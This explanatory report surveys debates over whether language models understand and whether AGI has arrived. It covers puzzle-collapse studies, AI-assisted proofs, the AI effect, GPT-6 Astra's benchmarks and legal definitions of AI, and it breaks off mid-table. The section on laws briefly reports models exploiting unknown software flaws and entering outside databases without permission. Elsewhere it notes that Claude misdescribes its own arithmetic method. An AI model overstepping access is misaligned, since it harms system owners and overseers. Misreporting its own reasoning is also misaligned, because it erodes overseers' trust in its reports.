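*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the tests had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. A 15-disk puzzle takes 32,767 moves. Even at five tokens a move, the answer would take over 160,000 tokens, but the models could write only 64,000. When the same models were asked for a short program that prints the solution, they did very well, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The reply also pointed out that the models had been marked as failing some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under certain rules, and six pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people.

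Long answers are also unforgiving. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with mistakes falling at random.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically zero |

A model with the same small error rate throughout would appear to collapse, though its grasp of the puzzle never changed.

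But this can't explain everything Apple found. Apple's researchers answered that the models had already failed on smaller, solvable River Crossing puzzles. They also gave the models the procedure for Checker Jumping, in which two rows of checkers swap places. With five checkers on each side, this takes only 35 moves, yet the models collapsed even earlier than on the Tower of Hanoi, and having the procedure again made no meaningful difference. The models' success at writing programs is not decisive either, because a program for the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks and a model could have memorised it.

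*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) re-ran two of the puzzles and found partial support for both sides. The models could solve River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when given solvable versions. A boat big enough to make these versions solvable also allows a simple repeating routine, so the puzzles are long but not very hard. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they worked through the solution a few moves at a time. Eight disks take 255 moves, which fits easily within the output limit. The models of mid-2025 had a real weakness in carrying out long procedures, but the reported collapse exaggerated it.

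### Do newer models still fail?

The puzzle and potemkin studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading models of December 2026. The failures on long puzzles are the least likely to have lasted. A current model with access to a computer can write a program, run it and return all 32,767 moves without a mistake. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which required it to work out unfamiliar rules and apply them over many moves. These results don't show how many disks it could manage without tools, but that matters less to most users.

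The potemkin finding is harder to dismiss on indirect evidence such as exam results. Newer models score much higher on exams, but the potemkin argument is that exam results can mislead, so only repeating the define-then-apply test would settle whether the gap has closed. The orbit study used a network trained specifically on orbits. Its result is evidence about what a network learns from prediction alone, so a better chatbot wouldn't overturn it.

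### New proofs

In 2026, AI produced mathematical results that it could not have copied. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) covers the period from May, when an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture about distances between points, to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero. Those points determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis in August and failed, though it improved a bound on a related problem.

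Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the November proof with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports his account that he steered the search and Claude supplied a key idea near the end. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

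Mathematicians outside Anthropic then checked the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled without errors and that independently written checkers accepted the proof. A checker can confirm only that a proof establishes its formal statement, so someone must also check that the statement correctly expresses the hypothesis. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the proof and its statement, after comparing the theorem with a version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted.

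Claude did more of the work on the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that transform every point of a space while keeping straight lines straight. The question is whether every operator of a certain well-behaved kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller flat slice of the space into itself. On 2 December, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that proves the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such slice. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the formal proof, ran it through three checkers and confirmed that its statement matches the original problem.

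*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that Claude read a construction from an OpenAI result on an easier version of the invariant subspace problem on 5 November, and had its proof of the harder version by 14 November. OpenAI's construction kept its building blocks separate, while Claude's linked copies of the same block through small disturbances. A graduate student who read a colleague's paper and altered its central idea to solve a harder problem would get credit for understanding that paper.

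### What the proofs settle

New proofs show that a model can do more than repeat its training data, which is what many people take "parrot" to mean, because the data contained no proof to repeat. They are also hard to reconcile with the word "haphazardly" in the 2021 paper's description of a language model. In the octopus story, A read sense into a vague reply, whereas Lean rejects a proof if even one step is invalid.

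A checker can pick out a good guess only if the model makes good guesses often enough. A critic could still credit the checker by supposing that the model guesses at random until something passes, but this is implausible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible strings of 100 tokens, and almost none are valid proofs of anything interesting.

The proofs neither support nor weaken Bender and Koller's claim about meaning, because a formal proof doesn't depend on any link between words and something outside language. A system can get further on form alone in formal mathematics than in any other subject. If someone replaced "prime" with "flurb" throughout the 17 million lines, Lean would still accept the proof. Lean checks proofs by following rules, much as the man in Searle's room answers questions, and few people think Lean understands number theory.

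Whether proving theorems shows understanding depends on what gives mathematical words their meaning. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a concept gets most of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. This view is probably most plausible for things like prime numbers, which nobody can see or touch. If it is right about primes, a system that can prove deep new theorems about them understands a good deal. Someone who thinks that meaning always requires contact with the world or an intention to communicate will disagree, however many theorems the system proves. On either view, a proof would not show that Claude knows what a physical object such as a coconut is.

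Mathematical ability may not carry over to other work, either. Williams suggests that models may be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Even in mathematics, a proof can show that something is true without helping anyone see why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran past 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The five-page paper on invariant subspaces is better evidence of understanding, because people can follow its idea.

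### Ability and performance

Psychologists and linguists distinguish ability from performance on a particular occasion. A fluent French speaker with laryngitis will fail an oral exam, and a student who has seen the answers can pass one without knowing any French. Similarly, tests sometimes underestimate or overestimate a language model's abilities.

BERT, the Google model that Bender and Koller discussed, scored 77% on a test of picking the assumption that makes an argument work, only about three points below untrained people. In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao showed that it relied on cues such as the word "not", which appeared more often in right answers than in wrong ones. On a version of the test that balanced these cues, its score fell to the level of guessing. Because models can use shortcuts like this, experiments that edit a model's internal board or use theorems new to everyone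 are better evidence of understanding than a high score on a fixed set of questions.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn that it is unfair to models to treat every failure as a lack of ability when something incidental may have caused it. The unsolvable river crossings are an extreme example, and the output limit is a more ordinary one. A fair comparison would test people under the same conditions, and few people could write out 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves without a mistake.

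A model can be competent at a task even when its method is unfamiliar. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the rough size of the answer while another computes that its last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead describes the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. This mismatch is a good reason not to trust Claude's accounts of its own reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model can't add.

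Their warning still allows us to judge some methods better than others. Whether a method keeps working in new cases is a fairer standard than whether it is familiar. Block's enormous table of replies, also an unfamiliar method, fails when a question is missing from it. Claude's way of adding works for sums it has never encountered. The orbit network's method didn't carry over to forces, so marking it down isn't prejudice in favour of Newton.

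### Several kinds of understanding

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggested in 2023 that there may be more than one kind of understanding. People tend to rely on compact ideas about causes, which they can learn from a few examples and apply in new situations. A language model may instead draw on far more statistical relationships than any person could hold in mind. Mitchell and Krakauer expected models to do better on problems where there is a great deal of recorded knowledge, and people to do better where data are scarce and causes matter.

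That division of labour has not held up well. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games from very little experience, and Claude solved the invariant subspace problem with a new construction. But the broader suggestion, that "understanding" covers several abilities, explains why the evidence looks so mixed. People usually have these abilities together, but a machine can have some without the others. One model can track an Othello board almost perfectly, and another can predict orbits without learning about forces.

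Mitchell and Krakauer's suggestion is too broad if it counts every pattern of success as its own kind of understanding, because even a printed tide table would then count as understanding the sea. It needs a minimum requirement that excludes the table, such as the ability to handle cases that nobody has already worked out. Othello-GPT meets that requirement for legal moves in Othello, and Claude meets it for a growing part of mathematics.

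## Has AGI already arrived, or does the standard keep moving?

Machines now prove famous theorems, pass the Turing test and learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. Fifty years ago, many researchers would have taken any of these as a sign of general intelligence. Sceptics now say each success showed how little intelligence the task required, while enthusiasts answer that sceptics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it.

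### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve an informal problem, critics said that this wasn't thinking. She called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorbed AI's successes and left AI researchers with the problems nobody had solved. Rodney Brooks, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, complained in 2002 that people find a piece of intelligence magical until researchers work out how to produce it, and then dismiss it as just a computation.

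The shortest version is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called Tesler's theorem, after the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler later said his actual claim was that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. This works well as a joke about critics, but as a definition it would make AGI impossible, because anything a machine managed to do would immediately stop counting as intelligence. A definition based on economically valuable work has a milder form of this problem if we keep updating the list of valuable work.

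### Chess before and after Deep Blue

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and that it might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

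IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a single game in February 1996 and in a six-game match in May 1997. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, but it could not hold a conversation about poetry. After the 1996 game, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He said a player could bypass deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings.

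The following year the computer scientist Drew McDermott made the same comparison in the same newspaper and drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that Deep Blue really did think about chess, just as an airplane flies even though its wings don't flap. The two men agreed about how the machine worked but disagreed about whether "thinking" refers to a method or a result.

### Discounting success or learning from it

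One explanation of the AI effect is that people discount what machines do, perhaps because they want to keep something special for themselves. In experiments on this published in 2023, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin first asked people which attributes AI shares with humans. Participants said AI shares the use of logic and language, but they saw having a personality, morals and relationships as distinctively human. In later studies, people who had read about advances in AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than people who hadn't read about them did.

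So news about machines can change which traits people say are essential to being human, at least during an experiment. But Santoro and Monin didn't ask what counts as intelligence, so a participant could give morality more weight and still agree that the machine was intelligent. The change needn't be a mistake, either. After Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees making tools in 1960, the anthropologist Louis Leakey replied that scientists would have to redefine tools, redefine man or accept chimpanzees as human. Anyone who then stopped defining man as the toolmaker was responding to new evidence about chimpanzees.

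The other explanation is that the machine's success showed the task never needed general ability. Hofstadter's case fits this well. He had predicted that a program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, but Deep Blue beat the champion without being able to hold a conversation, and he admitted he had been wrong. He would have been moving the goalposts if he had switched the test from chess to poetry after the machine won, without explaining why poetry was a better test.

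The critics were right that winning at chess didn't require generality. McDermott's point also holds, because a task can require intelligence without requiring general intelligence. A critic can say that special-purpose methods were enough for Go and translation too, but the argument is harder to make about a single program that does thousands of unrelated tasks, because that program has the generality Deep Blue lacked.

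The standard has also moved down. In 1970, according to Scientific American, Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, tell a joke, fight and play office politics. The "coffee test", often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Most current definitions leave out physical tasks, so a system could meet nearly all of them and still be unable to grease a car.

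### Reading too much into programs

People also make the opposite mistake and credit a program with understanding it lacks. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, the chatbot that Jones and Bergen used as the weak control in their Turing tests. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. If someone typed "I am unhappy", the program matched the words "I am", copied the rest into a stock sentence and printed "How long have you been unhappy?" Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

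The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read understanding or feeling into a program because its output looks like a person's. Researchers can make this mistake too. In the 1976 article *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott complained that his colleagues fooled themselves with flattering names for their programs. A programmer who labels code UNDERSTAND is describing what she hopes it does. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood. He thought the name of the General Problem Solver, a famous program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, had caused a lot of needless excitement, and that it should have been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

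The same caution applies to a test with AGI in its name. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model's success on ARC-AGI impressive but, despite the benchmark's name, no proof of AGI. If ARC Prize had left AGI out of the name, a score of 99.9% would be the same achievement, but probably fewer people would have taken it to mean that AGI had arrived.

### Claims from 2023 to early 2026

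In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, based on early access to OpenAI's GPT-4. They tried to invent tasks the model was unlikely to have seen, such as writing code that draws a unicorn. They concluded that one could reasonably see GPT-4 as an early, incomplete AGI, and they listed what it still lacked, including long-term memory, planning and the ability to keep learning. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same version of the model. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that critics largely agreed with Microsoft about what GPT-4 did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

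That October, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued in the magazine *Noema* that AGI was already here. They compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, a computer finished in 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but it is regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its operators could set it up for almost any calculation. By this reasoning, a model can be general even while it performs poorly. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language may be an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser notes that language doesn't work this way in people, since those who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess.

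Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim is less bold than their essay's headline. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, published within weeks of the essay, rated the same chatbots as Emerging AGI, the lowest general level. Both groups thought the models could do many kinds of tasks but often did them badly. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were willing to call that AGI, while most other people reserve the term for a higher level.

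In 2026 four researchers, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, took the argument further in a comment in *Nature*, whose title asked whether AI already has human-level intelligence and answered that the evidence is clear. Part of that evidence was success on the Turing test. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that the comment confuses performance on tests with the flexibility that AGI originally meant. They gave three main reasons:

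- Developers can train for a benchmark, and judges are easy to fool. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting conversational cues and gullible judges.
- The same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to sort photographs by whether they showed people, and could do it with photographs they had never seen.
- Current models lack lasting goals, struggle with long projects and need people to set up and correct their work.

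Their best evidence is a 2025 study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to hold back, while the models gave confident ratings. Matching ratings would therefore be a poor reason for a newspaper to replace its fact-checkers with a model.

The appeal to history is weaker. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors cite Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of general intelligence and then criticise definitions based on behaviour, but Legg and Hutter's own measure depends only on behaviour. The reply's argument about mathematics is also out of date. It plays down AI's solutions to open problems as fast recombination of known techniques, on problems that may have stayed open because few people had tried them. That explanation doesn't fit the Riemann hypothesis, which many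 people had tried to prove before Levent Alpöge did so with Claude in November. Alpöge steered the search, though, which fits the point about human help.

### September 2026

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Brockman said that "we're into the AGI era now". He expected OpenAI to "cross most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, Astra or the next one, though he didn't firmly say which. He recalled that the company had once imagined a moment that everyone would recognise, but said AGI had turned out to be "this blurry thing".

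*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Brockman, asked at a press briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler took this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term. The timing partly supports him. Until April 2026, OpenAI would have had to prove a declaration of AGI to a panel, because the declaration could have ended its payments to Microsoft. By September, it could declare AGI without that proof or any contractual effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had himself recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

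Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two earlier times Huang had said this. On a podcast in March, one of the two, he treated AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that some computer scientists avoid the term because nobody can measure it, and that others accuse companies of liking it for that reason. Huang's September post didn't mention the billion-dollar criterion, which no AI had met.

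### Objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus called the Astra model a genuine advance, but expected it to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that OpenAI had given an early look to enthusiasts but not sceptics.

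Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI, told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first objection is strange, because Goertzel is an experienced researcher, and a machine that could do everything he can would exceed most definitions of AGI. He was presumably talking about the work he had given it. The complaint about creativity is harder to reconcile with Astra's work in mathematics. Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous record of 240, though it is unclear how much of the idea was Astra's.

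Joscha Bach, another of the pioneers, objects to the way the models learn. He says a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. Someone who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute for 70 years would get through about 3 billion words. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 3,000 times as many. Bach's objection matters if intelligence is measured by the efficiency of learning, as Chollet measures it, but not if it is defined only by what the finished system can do.

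Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he is confident that people will find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure would disqualify Astra under Shane Legg's proposal for minimal AGI, in which teams search for a weak point for months, but not under the Levels of AGI, which require only "most" tasks. Walsh also doubts that there will ever be a single test for something with "general" in its name. Chess supports his view, since computers mastered it without becoming generally intelligent.

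Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, went further. She doesn't accept that Astra is AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. OpenAI's Charter uses economic value as the threshold without explaining why, and its phrase "generally smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans or smarter at what. These are good reasons to reject the bare announcement that Astra is AGI. But some definitions are precise enough to apply, and anyone who states which one they are using can still get an answer.

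The economist Basil Halperin looks at markets instead. He told Roytburg that if investors expected AI to cause explosive growth, real interest rates would rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Rates have climbed three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on AI, but Astra's release added little. This is decent evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon. It doesn't show whether a machine can match a skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, since a machine could do so for years before growth took off.

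### What Astra scored outside ARC-AGI

OpenAI published results on several dozen benchmarks at the launch. These six cover mathematics, office work, programming and general expertise.

| Test | What it covers | Astra | Best model from another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | 90.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long computer tasks | 59.3% | 55.5% |
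| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a command line | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Automating professional work | 41.4% | 31.4% |

Astra's scores are uneven, as one would expect from a jagged profile, meaning abilities far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. But the scores can't establish that Astra has such a profile, because the tests differ in difficulty and OpenAI's tables compare Astra with other models, not with people. A score of 41% might be better than any office worker would get or worse than all of them.

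The last column weakens the case for dating AGI to 3 September. Every score in it comes from Anthropic's models, which were within a few points of Astra on three of the six tests and ahead on one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also led Astra by 65.7 to 61.2 on a broad index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. If these results made Astra AGI, it is hard to see why Fable 5.1 wouldn't qualify too. Astra stood out most on ARC-AGI-3, where the best rival in OpenAI's table scored 30.2%.

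Some of the excitement also came from work that Astra didn't do. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and that Astra put it into a form a computer could check. A result that a company's systems produce together is not evidence of what any one of them can do alone.

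### Standards fixed in advance

The obvious way to keep a standard from moving is to write it down before the machine exists. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage set out ten tasks and a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, took the optimistic side. Both agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They said that four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two need experts and four push the most proficient humans to their limits. They didn't say which tasks belong to which group, but the order of the list suggests it.

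| Human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the text; write engaging, accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

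The bet's rules exclude ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task, because people also prepare before they write a screenplay. A task counts if AI could feasibly do it at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, so AI doesn't fail merely because nobody tried. A panel acceptable to both men decides the outcome. If AI succeeds by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses, and if it fails, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, someone who cared only about the money would need to be at least 91% sure of success to take Brundage's side.

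The written standard was still inexact. Marcus and Brundage later had to specify that the obituaries should match those in the New York Times. They also narrowed the mathematics task after a mathematician raised concerns. An AI must now convert all 20 papers in a set of 20 whose proofs rely on results already in the formal libraries. What counts as "Pulitzer-calibre" will remain a matter of opinion, and the judges have broad discretion.

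The bar is also very high. A system that passed all six of the easier tasks would still need two of the four hardest, so almost nobody would pass. Forrester, a consultancy, accused Marcus of changing the subject by helping to write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, and then answering Huang with tasks that look more like superintelligence. The bet in fact came ten months before that definition, but Forrester is right that a system could fail the bet and still be AGI by the definition Marcus signed.

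On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, and the judges haven't ruled yet. The mathematics task now looks within reach, because AI has helped produce 17 million lines of checkable proof for the Riemann hypothesis alone. The games task resembles ARC-AGI-3, but commercial video games are far larger than ARC Prize's grids, and the bet also requires original puzzles.

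AGI has arrived by the standard Forrester published in August 2025. Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools, and it expected AGI to develop in four stages. It says Astra has just reached the first, "competent" AGI, though the model loses what it learns in a session when the session ends, and its collaboration is weak.

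Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria first, but they are odd. A first-stage system only has to be effective "within a specific domain" and under close supervision, so it can be AGI without being general or autonomous. The scoring is also generous. Forrester cites tools that Astra wrote for itself while playing ARC-AGI-3 and says nobody told Astra to write them. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote them in a separate setup that gave it a place to run code, which the human players didn't have.

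### Astra under each definition

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, checked Astra against a long list of proposed tests on 10 September. It noted that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a threshold. It could list only "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier models, for both the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by creating something its designers can't explain. The table below covers the main definitions and adds results up to December.

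| Definition or test | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | No published test of Astra; GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 passed | Probably passes |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's generality | Mathematics, programming, computer use and games | Yes, like the chatbots of 2023 |
| Forrester's first stage | Forrester's own assessment | Yes, barely |
| ARC Prize: acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human | Beat the median player's action count on 96% of levels, in small closed games | Not established |
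| OpenAI's Charter | No GDPval score at launch; 65% of marks on Epoch AI's staff work | Open, leaning no |
| Huang's billion-dollar company | No such company | Not established |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | No task done by 3 September, as far as Marcus knew | No ruling yet |
| Levels of AGI, Competent | Nobody has built the full benchmark | Not tested |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score of 100 | No published score | Not tested |
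| DeepMind's ten-faculty profile | No published profile | Not tested |
| Legg's minimal AGI | No published search for weak points | Not tested |
| Gubrud's 1997 definition | No trial across industrial and military work | Not tested |
| Hassabis's 1911 test | Needs a model trained only on knowledge from before general relativity | Astra can't take it |
| Universal intelligence | Nobody can calculate it, and it has no pass mark | No verdict possible |

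EconoTimes also treats the question of the Charter as open. The answer leans towards no because Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later and stronger version, still fell short of the standard it sets for employees.

The three favourable verdicts come from the least demanding definitions in the table. Nobody has yet assessed Astra against the definitions that try to cover all of cognition and compare it with a specified group of people. Some of that work would be slow and expensive, but the test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues has existed since October 2025, and they have used it to score GPT-5. Astra's result on the battery would probably depend on memory. When a long session in OpenAI's programming tool exceeds the text Astra can handle at once, the model can keep notes and search earlier parts of the session. Brockman regards the choice between written notes and memory inside the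 network as a detail, while Hendrycks's group regards notes as a way of hiding a missing ability. Astra's score for memory storage could therefore depend on whether the marker gave credit for notes.

### One claim under six kinds of definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, from June 2026, approached the same problem more systematically. It sorted definitions of AGI into families by what each one counts as an achievement. It then assessed, under each family, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

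| Family | What it counts | Is the claim established? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on tasks | Yes |
| Levels of capability | A place in a scheme of levels | No |
| Psychometric | A profile of mental abilities | No |
| Skill acquisition | How efficiently a system learns | No |
| Economic | Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence of replacement |
| Deflationary | Nothing, because it rejects the yes-or-no question | No verdict |

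The claim passes under the first family partly because of its wording. Requiring only "many" tasks is a weak standard, even with "a well-educated adult" as the comparison, since a calculator outperforms well-educated adults at many kinds of sum. According to the paper, better evidence is unlikely to end the disagreement. Calling something intelligent, like calling it art, is partly a judgement of its worth, so people who agree on every test result may still apply the word differently.

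The verdicts need updating because they rest on sources from 2024 and 2025. As evidence about skill acquisition, the paper cites the winning score of 24% in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest, but OpenAI reports that Astra scores 95.0% on that benchmark. The psychometric verdict has not been checked against newer results in this way.

The framework also includes an audit of who wrote a definition, who gains from a favourable verdict, who checks it and who can change it. Huang gave no definition to audit, and his company sells AI chips. Forrester wrote its own criteria, did its own scoring and sells advice on what to do next. Marcus and Brundage do better because neither can decide their bet alone. The framework itself would do poorly, because a single author chose the definitions, designed the criteria and did all the scoring. The paper says others need to repeat the exercise before anyone treats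 it as validated.

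## How do laws define AI, and what do unclear definitions cost?

An official who enforces a law on AI has to decide which products it covers, while a researcher can leave open whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) found that policy documents tend to define AI differently from AI researchers. They surveyed researchers, collected 40 policy documents and sorted the definitions with Russell and Norvig's scheme, which separates definitions that compare AI with humans from those that describe rational thought or action.

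Of the 18 researchers who wrote their own definition of AI, 72% described what a system does, such as solving a specified problem, without comparing it to people. The sample is small, but in a second survey 66% of 86 researchers also preferred this kind of definition. By contrast, 57% of the definitions in policy documents compared machines with human thought or behaviour. Another 15 documents recommended AI policies without defining AI. The documents are a less direct guide to what legislators think, since companies and campaign groups wrote some of them.

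Researchers agreed more about which technologies are AI than about how to define it. The first survey gave its 98 respondents no definition, yet 93% classed Apple's assistant Siri as AI, 80% classed automated number-plate readers as AI, and 74% said the same of software that compares police booking photographs. Nobody picked binoculars. Only the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, seriously divided them, with 60% classing it as AI. But an earlier study had found that city employees did not regard the plate readers or the photo software as AI. If those employees had been applying a law on AI, they could have failed to apply it to either system.

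### Why a human standard is hard to enforce

A British parliamentary committee document defined AI partly as software that would "simulate elements of human behaviour such as learning, reasoning and classification". An inspector could not easily apply this definition to a licence plate reader. The camera classifies characters, as a person does, but it reads thousands of plates an hour by a method no person uses. Because the definition is unclear, the maker could advertise the camera as imitating human skill and still argue in court that it is a simple scanner.

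A stricter wording, such as "performs as well as a human", would need a reference group, a set of tasks and a pass mark for every product. Researchers have spent years working on these for a handful of leading models. A looser wording would cover too much, as Minsky's definition does by counting a pocket calculator as intelligent.

A 2018 US defence law defines AI loosely. It gives five alternative definitions, including systems that think or act like a human and systems that act rationally, and a system need meet only one of them. Together, the definitions cover most of Russell and Norvig's grid. This looseness does little harm in a law that sets out what the Pentagon should study, but it would be a poor basis for imposing fines.

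Krafft and colleagues also worried that human-based definitions draw attention to hypothetical machines and away from systems already in use. The plate readers support this concern, but some of the hypothetical dangers have since become real. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to putting California's AI law into practice, cites models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. A definition now has to cover these models as well as systems like the plate readers.

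### The OECD and EU definitions, piece by piece

Krafft's group recommended a definition adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. It covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The OECD's November 2023 revision drops "human-defined" and allows for implicit objectives, because a system can pick up a goal from its training data that nobody wrote down. It adds "content" to the list of outputs, which brings in chatbots and image generators. It also requires the system to infer from its input how to generate its outputs.

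The definition in Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, closely follows the revised version. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 split the Act's definition into seven elements.

| Element | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
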